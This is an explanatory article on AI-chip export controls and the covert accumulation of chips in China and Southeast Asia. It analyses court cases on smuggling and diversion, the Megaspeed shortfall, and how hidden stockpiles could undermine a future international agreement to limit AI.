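# Covert accumulation of AI chips: smuggling, diversion and secret stockpiles

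## AI chips, the controls on them and the ways of acquiring them unseen

Covert accumulation of AI chips means building up a stock of advanced processors while hiding their existence, location or ownership from anyone trying to count or restrict them. An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial-intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to such chips through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. Buyers in China have obtained restricted chips anyway. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, gives a central estimate that smuggled chips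 made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Another kind of concealment, so far only a possibility, could arise if governments agreed to limit AI. A state that wanted to break the agreement would need chips that the other parties did not know about. The machines and much of the paperwork would be the same as in today's trade, but different people would be hiding the chips, and from different people.

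### Chips, servers and a common unit

Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, and each multiplication breaks up into small sums that do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor does a few of those sums at a time, while an AI chip does thousands. The definition of an AI chip is a matter of convention. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI's near future, sets the threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,000, with a further condition on performance density. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, its best chip of 2021, narrowly qualifies. US export rules also use TPP.

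Data centers almost always buy AI chips already installed in AI servers. Server builders such as Super Micro and Dell combine several AI chips (usually eight) with ordinary processors, memory, network links, power supplies and cooling in each machine. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms and can draw about ten kilowatts. A courier can carry a few loose chips in a bag, but large consignments mostly travel as servers.

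To train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, developers split the work across tens of thousands of chips or more, which exchange results over fast links. With fewer chips, the same training run takes longer or the developer settles for a smaller model. Running a finished model also takes chips, and more of them as the number of users grows, but that work is easier to divide among separate sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the leading system of March 2025 at 200,000 chips. If the trends of the time continued, the leading system of 2030 would use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power. A smuggling operation probably has to acquire about 10,000 chips, a twentieth of the number in the 2025 system, before it makes much difference to frontier training.

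AI chips differ so much in speed that quantities are usually converted to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second (those done without a shortcut that skips zeros) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Nvidia's specifications give 624 trillion of these operations per second for the A100 and 1,979 trillion for the H100, a ratio of 0.315. Four hundred A100s therefore equal 126 H100e, the figure Epoch AI's table of alleged smuggling cases gives for one consignment of that size. The same ratio appears in the sales data in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, where 226,324 A100s from the second quarter of 2022 count as 71,362 H100e.

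Newer chips count as more than one H100e each. Epoch AI's table of cases also includes about 50,000 chips that one cloud company allegedly could not account for. About four-fifths of them were B200s, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. The table converts all 50,000 to roughly 111,000 H100e, which implies about 2.5 H100e per B200 if each of the remaining chips counts as one.

The H100e measures only arithmetic performance. An H200 counts as one H100e because it matches the H100's arithmetic performance, even though it has far more memory, an advantage in running large models. A stock of 100,000 H100e made up of A100s would contain about 317,000 chips. It would need more than three times as many servers as the same capacity in H100s, more electricity and much more networking, so it would be less suited to training than its H100e total suggests. The Decoder's *Global AI compute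 hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, with a power demand of over ten gigawatts.

### From a design to a rack

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends a design to TSMC, which spends months printing it onto silicon wafers and then cuts the wafers into individual dies. Each die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory built in stacked layers. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the die and the memory stacks side by side on a common base, a step called advanced packaging.

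At this point the chips are about as easy to count as they will ever be. TSMC knows how many packages it has finished, the memory makers know how many stacks they sold and to whom, and Nvidia knows how many chips it received and what it charged for them. Outsiders can estimate the number fairly closely from published revenue and Nvidia's statements about shipments. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* expresses most confidence in its Nvidia figures and least in those for Amazon's Trainium chips, which rely on indirect evidence.

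The finished chips go to server builders, who record each machine's serial number, contents, customer and delivery address. When a server crosses a border, someone files a customs declaration with its value and tariff category, though the category may not reveal the chip model. Epoch AI combines such customs data with domestic production figures to estimate which countries the chips are in. If an export needs a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the controls, also has the application on file.

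After that, the records are split among several firms. The largest cloud companies buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder, but smaller customers buy through a distributor, which may supply a reseller that sells the machines on. Each firm has its own invoices, and none has a record of the whole chain. The operator of the data center where the machines end up knows what is installed there, since it has to repair the machines and pay for their electricity, but it has no general duty to tell the manufacturer or BIS. A server builder can therefore have a genuine record of a delivery to a company that never meant to keep the machines. Most of the concealment in today's trade happens between the delivery the builder records and the machines' arrival at the data center.

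A buyer can also order chips of its own design from a foundry (a contract chip factory), using another company to hide its identity. US rules try to block this by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-center chip, unless they can establish otherwise. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how BIS narrowed the ways of rebutting that presumption in November 2026.

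### The controls on chips for China, 2022 to 2026

Before 2022 the US government restricted particular Chinese companies, notably Huawei from 2019, and some chipmaking machinery. In October 2022 BIS imposed controls on all chips above certain technical limits. Those limits combined a chip's processing speed with the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower links but largely the same processing speed. BIS ended this in October 2023 by tightening the limits and widening their scope. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker chip that fell below the new limits.

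In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, which halted sales. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). By then China had imported very large numbers of H20s. Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself, and the lawful trade did not resume.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would also allow sales to China of far better chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then the Bureau (BIS) had reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial and in practice refused nearly all of them. Under the new rule it decides case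 by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, while a B200 has around two and a half times that, well above the limit.

Under the rule, exporters must certify that their shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what they ship to customers in the United States, and that these exports will not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cited an estimate that the terms would let China buy just under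 a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were likely to make that year. They doubted that American officials could do much to check compliance once the chips were in China.

In mid-July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The obstacle by then was largely Beijing, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first deliveries had arrived, but that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

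By November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval, according to Reuters figures in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the 600,000 figure is right, the Hong Kong warehouses held nearly as much computing capacity as Epoch AI's central estimate for everything smuggled into China through 2025. But the figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the H100 price implied by Epoch AI's smuggling cases, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the count is too high. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company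 had stopped these shipments, but she gave no reason.

As of early December 2026, American companies may still apply to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia is not shipping any, and Blackwell chips remain off limits. Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a licence to send chips to data centers abroad that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Congress may soon write some of these restrictions into law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

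Export rules have been reversed so often that a chip's legal status can depend on the month it was shipped. Nvidia could ship an H20 to Shenzhen in March 2025 as an ordinary export, but the same shipment in May would have been a violation without a licence. By the autumn, the US government was willing to allow the shipment, but the Chinese government was rejecting it.

### Four ways to get chips, and who is kept in the dark

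Smuggling is moving chips into a country in breach of export controls. Diversion is redirecting chips to a place, owner or use other than the one declared when they were sold or made. Stockpiling is acquiring more chips or chip parts than are currently needed, lawfully or not, and holding them for later. Remote rental is paying to use another company's chips in that company's data center, so that only data crosses the border.

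Smuggling, diversion and secret stockpiling overlap. Nearly all large-scale smuggling begins as diversion, because someone has to give the seller a false destination or buyer. Epoch AI bases its estimates on this, counting chips both when they leave the legitimate supply chain and when they appear on the Chinese market. But diversion can also happen without a chip moving, and a stockpile can be legal. Three borderline cases show the boundaries between these categories, and in each it helps to ask whether the chip is being hidden, and from whom.

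Suppose a Chinese company lawfully buys a thousand chips the day before a ban takes effect. If it has no immediate use for them, it is stockpiling, but not secretly, because Nvidia has a record of the sale and customs officers have the declaration. The stockpile can become secret later without any further purchase. Once the chips are in China, the owner can move, sell or store them, and no American official has a right to know which. The sales record still proves that the chips arrived, but it doesn't show where they are three years later or whether they still work.

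Suppose a Chinese company owns a chip in a Malaysian data center, and the chip has never been to China. The controls still apply, because BIS considers where a buyer is headquartered as well as where the goods are going. The January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies buying for sites abroad. If the company evaded this by having a Malaysian firm pose as the owner, the chip has been diverted, though not smuggled into China. It is still at the address on its shipping papers, so an inspector who checked only its location would find nothing wrong. The data center's staff can see the chip at any time, but the buyer is hiding who owns it from BIS and perhaps from Nvidia.

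If the Malaysian firm really owns the chip and rents it to the Chinese company, the arrangement is remote rental. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, such rental was generally legal, subject to some screening of customers and uses. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries. Rental leaves better records than a sale because, as Tang and Tran point out, cloud companies meter their customers' use to bill them. Tang and Tran add that these companies can cut a customer off. The weakness is that an intermediary can mask the customer's identity.

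The last case is a smuggled chip that a dealer in China openly offers for sale. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so dealers can advertise to attract customers. Epoch AI cites an August 2024 *New York Times* investigation that found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock them. The chip is concealed only from BIS and the American companies upstream. They can read the advertisements, but they can't see the route the chip took, the serial number that would identify its first buyer, or the name of the dealer's customer. Because the trade is so open in China, journalists have been able to interview brokers and count vendors, which would be much harder if Chinese police were pursuing the sellers.

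Since Beijing began restricting imports, smugglers can also find themselves hiding chips from Chinese authorities rather than American ones. Anyone who carried one of the licensed H200s from Hong Kong to the mainland without Chinese approval would be hiding it primarily from Chinese customs, because US export controls already treat Hong Kong as part of China.

The four routes are also substitutes for one another. Tang and Tran expect that tighter limits on renting chips would push some Chinese firms towards buying them, including through diversion and smuggling, and that plentiful legal H200s would reduce demand for rented chips. A fall in smuggling alone is therefore weak evidence of how much computing power Chinese developers have.

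### Two settings

In the export-control setting, private firms and brokers do most of the hiding, and they hide from the US government and American suppliers. The Chinese government has no duty to help the investigators. BIS needs to know whether chips it meant to keep out of China have got in, so it does not count chips that China bought lawfully or made itself.

An agreement to limit AI would reverse most of this. The parties would presumably have to declare all their AI chips, whatever their origin, and inspectors or other governments would compare the declarations with their own findings. A state would be the most likely to hide chips, and not necessarily China. The United States has more chips than any other country, and its partners would want to check its declaration too.

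The thousand chips bought the day before the ban become a secret stockpile once the state leaves them off its declaration, even though every purchase was legal. For the chip in Malaysia, the agreement would have to specify whether the host country or the owner's country reports it. Otherwise the chip could be counted twice or not at all. In the case of the openly traded chip, the Chinese government may not know how many smuggled chips its companies hold, since firms that bought them have reason to keep quiet for fear of losing American suppliers. An honest declaration could therefore fall well short of the true number, and inspectors who found the shortfall would have to decide whether the government had cheated or just kept poor records.

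The record of smuggling is only a partial guide to what a state could hide. It shows how people evade the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has almost no access to China, where the chips end up. A government could use its own factories, secrecy laws and military sites, which private brokers don't have, but it might also face inspectors with rights of entry that BIS has never had in China. It could also hide domestically made chips, which today's investigators have little reason to look for. If Huawei designed an accelerator, a Chinese foundry made it and the army delivered it to a government warehouse, the chip would not cross a border or appear in an American company's sales records.

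## Buying through shell companies and resellers

Most of the AI-chip smuggling that American prosecutors have described starts with an ordinary purchase. A company outside China asks a server builder or reseller for a price, names an acceptable end user (the party that will run the machines), pays by bank transfer and takes delivery. At this stage the only false statement may be the one about the end user. Then someone repacks the goods, labels them as a more ordinary product on the next customs papers, and sends them to mainland China or Hong Kong.

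Public knowledge of these schemes comes mainly from indictments and criminal complaints, which contain accusations rather than findings. A few defendants have pleaded guilty, and the others are presumed innocent.

### From order to shipment

A front company can be simple. *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) describes a Florida case in which two of the four defendants allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company they owned that had never handled a property deal. A third defendant, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied the chips. Prosecutors say the group got 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025.

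Smugglers can obtain chips more easily by buying them inside the United States, because a sale between two American companies needs no export licence. Prosecutors found buyers doing this in an investigation they named Operation Gatekeeper. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, middlemen falsely claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence, and had them sent to several American warehouses. Workers there allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", a nonexistent company. The export papers allegedly described the contents as generic computer parts.

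Alan Hsu, a Houston businessman who pleaded guilty in the Gatekeeper case in October 2025, and his company, Hao Global, received more than $50 million from China to pay for the chips. The Wire China traced one payment through the court documents. A firm called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a $1.5 million deposit on a $55.6 million order. The order was for 300 baseboards, circuit boards that carry eight chips each, with a total of 2,400 H100s and H200s at about $23,000 a chip. Lenovo's payment came from a Texas customer, and the payment itself would not have revealed the transfer two days earlier.

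In a newer case, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, a computer dealer, of sending export-controlled servers to China with false paperwork. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reported that Lui's company, EarthMade, took in more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. These payments look odder still because shipping companies normally charge for moving goods and don't pay for the goods themselves. The firms that sold Lui the servers would not have known who was paying him, so his bank was better placed to notice.

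### What a seller checks

Under US rules, exporters should trace the end user even when goods pass through several intermediaries, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a briefing by C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade through public records. In practice, a server builder mostly examines the company that places the order. The builder screens that company's name against government blacklists, asks who will use the machines and has the customer sign a certificate. If the customer is a reseller, the builder may never speak to the next buyer. Nearly everything in the builder's file, from the company profile to the data-center lease, comes from the customer.

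One failed order suggests how far a buyer can get with such papers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*, Tommy Shad English of Atlanta, acting for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company in October 2023 for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going there, but prosecutors say that he and two partners, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, always intended to send them there. In a group chat in June 2023, Kelly warned that the seller wanted details of English's company and its customers, and English replied that he had faked them weeks before.

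English paid more than $20 million in January 2024, three months after placing the order. He then asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into an email about the compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. In February the chips' designer tried to verify the Thai end user and could not, and the sale was never completed. In April English asked the same seller for 500 servers on behalf of a different Thai company and signed another end-user certificate, but that deal also failed. The Daily Signal reported that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off federal law enforcement.

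English's certificates did not stop either order. The buyers' blunder and a check by Nvidia, which was not a party to the sale, stopped the larger order. Nvidia's check might have been enough without the blunder, but a routine review that relied on English's answers would probably have let the servers ship.

Sellers also have limited legal incentive to investigate their customers. A criminal conviction for an export violation requires proof that the offender acted wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction without proving intent. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, $252 million for sending $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). But that fine was for the company's own shipments.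 When a customer lies to a server builder and then re-exports the machines, the customer commits the unlawful export. To hold the builder liable, investigators have to show that someone there knew or ignored obvious warnings. Asking the customer more questions may lose the order and brings the seller little benefit.

### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far involves people inside the seller, Super Micro. On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men linked to the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the accusations without naming Super Micro, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns its people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang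 "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker and contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors identify only as Company-1, what to order from Super Micro. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then had a logistics firm put the machines in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly produced false records to persuade Super Micro's compliance staff that Company-1 was using the servers itself.

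Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, though not all of them were necessarily diverted. The U.S. Department of Justice gives an amount for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. Prosecutors say the scheme as a whole sent "massive quantities" there, so the total diverted was presumably much higher than $510 million.

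The number of servers is also uncertain. An FBI official spoke of hundreds, which would mean each cost well over $2 million. But in one of Lui's alleged orders, 27 restricted servers cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys nearly 9,000 servers, with some 70,000 chips if each holds eight. The real number was probably lower, because part of the money went on B200 servers, which cost more, but thousands fits the evidence much better than hundreds. Even half of 70,000 chips would be several times the 10,000 or so that begin to matter for frontier training. At the same price per server, the shipments of April and May 2025 would have contained as many as 1,800 servers, weighing more than 200 tonnes in total.

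Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the text of the indictment, reports that they put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1 to control what auditors could visit, and helped to produce false leases to make it look as though Company-1 had enough data-center space for the machines. The leases suggest that someone at Super Micro had asked where a company of this kind could be running so many servers.

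For the audits, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummies, non-working copies of Super Micro's servers. When Super Micro's auditors came in August 2025, some of the dummies were in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December, and surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing for it. They unpacked dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so that they could move them, and packed the machines back into Super Micro's boxes.

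A dummy server is enough to fool an inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers, but plugging one in would have exposed it immediately. Keeping the servers in a warehouse was also a warning sign. AI servers lose value quickly and earn nothing while boxed, so a genuine operator would have rushed to install them.

Super Micro's board has investigated its exports twice. After the accounting firm EY resigned as its auditor in 2024, a director reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade the controls. The alleged scheme was running at the time (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). A second inquiry, led by two independent directors with outside lawyers and forensic accountants, ended in August 2026. The company said it had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, and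 that it had dismissed or disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy. It also said it had found no sales of controlled products to banned companies or people. That finding would not rule out the alleged scheme, which involved selling to a company that was not banned.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he did so under a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed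 that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Sun's sentencing is six months after the new trial date, which would leave time for him to testify, though that is a guess. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the company was a victim.

Sun's plea makes it much harder to dismiss the central story as a prosecutor's theory. It doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did, and no jury has heard that evidence yet.

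In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan also indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, the chips were Nvidia's B300s, a later model than any in the American indictment. If the Taiwanese charges hold up, the case would show that employees of the chip's designer can also help buyers evade its checks.

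### Smaller cases, and what exposed them

In two more cases, Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would use the servers the men were buying. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers were worth about $390 million, might contain Nvidia chips, and had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. He did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Singapore charged the men with fraud because it does not enforce American export controls as such, but lying to a supplier is a crime there wherever the goods end up.

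In the other, a California company called ALX Solutions allegedly told Super Micro that its customer was Metacarbon, a Singapore firm. An American export control officer stationed in Singapore visited the address and found no such company there. Federal prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025.

| Case | Period | Chips | Value | Route | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
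| Blocked Thai order | Oct 2023 to Feb 2024 | 600 servers with controlled Nvidia chips, of 750 ordered | $170m, never delivered | California to Thailand, then China | Seller spotted a China-based partner on an email; Nvidia could not verify the buyer | Three men face charges (March 2026) |
| Singapore fraud case | 2023 to 2024 | Servers that may hold Nvidia chips | $390m | United States to Singapore to Malaysia; final stop unknown | Anonymous tip | Three men face fraud charges (February 2025) |
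| Metacarbon | 2022 to 2025 | H100s and other Nvidia chips | About $28m on one invoice | California to Singapore and Malaysia, then China | US officer could not find the end user | Two people charged (August 2025) |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | H100s and H200s | At least $160m, including attempts | US warehouses to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Starting point not public; agents detained some goods | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty (October 2025); two others charged |
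| Florida | Sept 2023 to Nov 2025 | 400 A100s sent; 50 H200s and ten H100 machines stopped | $3.9m received from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Starting point not public; agents stopped two exports | Four people indicted (November 2025) |
| EarthMade | 2023 to 2024 | Servers with restricted chips | Over $300m | Malaysia and Singapore | Starting point not public | Lui arrested (October 2026) |

These values measure different things, so their total would have no clear meaning. The Florida sum is what the defendants received from China, the Gatekeeper sum includes chips that were never exported, and the Thai sum is the price of an order that was never fully paid for.

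Most of the known triggers came from outside the seller's ordinary paperwork: an informant in Singapore, an officer who visited an address, and Nvidia's separate look into the Thai buyer. The seller's own review clearly helped only with the blocked order, where the buyers had done little to hide who they were. Super Micro's compliance staff raised the alarm, but people senior to them were allegedly involved in the diversion. The indictment in that case came three months after the Commerce Department's inspection, which may have prompted the investigation, but prosecutors did not explain in their announcement how it began.

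Prosecutions are poor evidence that sellers' routine checks rarely work. When a seller turns away a dubious customer after the first phone call, there is no crime to prosecute, so the incident never reaches court. Well-run schemes that nobody has noticed don't reach court either. Prosecutions therefore over-represent smugglers who got past the first check but were careless enough to fail a later one, such as three men who discussed their plans in a group chat called "GPU Partnership".

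Cases also reach court long after the chips have gone. The Thai order collapsed in February 2024, but the arrests came in March 2026. Lui's alleged shipments ended in 2024, almost two years before his arrest. The Gatekeeper investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, but the 400 A100s in the Florida case had already left. Sentences can be well below the legal maximum of 20 years. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reported that a federal court in California had sentenced a defendant in June to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips. The sentence may be from the Metacarbon case, which prosecutors from the same district brought. By comparison, Kelly promised millions of dollars in profit on every order in a draft pitch to potential partners.

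### Restricted chips in public records

C4ADS (2026) provides evidence beyond court cases, drawn from Chinese government procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data. According to the procurement records, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The trade data contained 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The paper also examines the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

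The university purchases averaged about $30,000 a chip. Many were small items in large contracts for whole computer systems, and the suppliers were often regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorised. For example, a research institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s from Unigroup Guoxin for a communications platform. Unigroup Guoxin was not an authorised Nvidia distributor when C4ADS checked in June 2026.

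Those contracts are good evidence that restricted chips are on sale in China, but weaker evidence that anyone smuggled these particular chips. Nvidia could sell A100s to China freely until October 2022, and some of the four may have been in a reseller's stock since then. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s, which remained legal to sell to China for another year, and it had only invited bids. A recent chip such as a B200 would be much stronger evidence of smuggling, because selling one to China without a licence has never been legal.

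The 50 shipments are more direct evidence of the trade because they have dates and routes. They average $268,000 each, about the price of one eight-chip server, so the typical consignment was probably a single machine or the loose chips for one. Together they are worth about half a percent of what Company-1 allegedly bought from Super Micro. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. A shipment declared as "computer parts" would not be counted. The searches therefore find smugglers who described their goods fairly honestly on customs forms, which the large operators in the court cases allegedly did not do.

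### Nvidia's denials

In mid-May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and that the newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes and would not fit in a backpack. The Super Micro indictment alleges that half a billion dollars' worth of servers with Nvidia chips went to China over about three weeks ending around the time he spoke. The following month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing that chip smuggling was happening.

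Nvidia now makes a narrower argument. Its spokesperson told Gerut in May 2026 that unlawful diversion is "a recipe for failure", because the company does not service or support diverted systems, and that its own due diligence had led to prosecutions. The blocked Thai order gives some support to the claim about due diligence. It is doubtful that the lack of support made diversion fail in these cases, since Company-1 went on ordering for two years and customers in China would probably not have kept paying for servers they could not get to work. The Trump administration evidently does not consider the problem solved. It has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 posts for BIS in fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce for export controls.

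Huang's point about weight may apply better to newer equipment. Two people can move a boxed eight-chip server with a trolley, and a logistics firm can repack hundreds of them in a rented warehouse. A liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs specialist installation and a building designed for it, and is much harder to move across two borders under a false description. A Chinese buyer who wants one may find it simpler to leave it in Malaysia and disguise who owns or uses it.

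## Chips that go missing from cloud companies, and chips rented from them

A cloud company, which buys servers and rents out their computing power, has real data centers and paying customers, so an order for several thousand chips looks like ordinary growth. The shell companies in the court cases had to invent a place for the machines to run. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 allegedly used false leases and dummy servers to pass for a business that could use what it bought. A real cloud company could show inspectors genuine leases and working machines while it diverted the surplus.

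Outsiders also find it hard to count a cloud company's chips. These companies often rent space in other firms' buildings, so their machines may be in many places and on the books of several subsidiaries. New servers wait in warehouses for power and cooling, faulty ones go back to the supplier, and whole racks move when a lease ends. Boxed servers were a warning sign at Company-1, which claimed to be using them, but an expanding cloud company nearly always has some. Unless inspectors record serial numbers, they can count the same machine twice at different sites.

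### The Megaspeed case

The largest known discrepancy is at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, according to Tom's Hardware. Using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, Bloomberg found that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. More than half was Blackwell equipment, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of the investigation. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips makes up roughly two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch AI's table of diversion cases.

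Bloomberg later found another shortfall of the same size. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and the count was 50,000 too low, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two shortfalls may involve the same chips. If so, Nvidia's inspectors could have found every machine on their list and still missed 50,000 chips, because the list was incomplete.

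That would fit what Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025, when it said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-center operators. Two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment.

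Megaspeed's ownership matters as much as the chip count because US rules also consider where a buyer's parent company is based. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. A hidden Chinese parent could mean that even the 86,000 catalogued chips needed licences, although they had never left Southeast Asia. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes a weekday when only two employees were at the Singapore office, but this is weak evidence, since a cloud company's machines and technicians are elsewhere.

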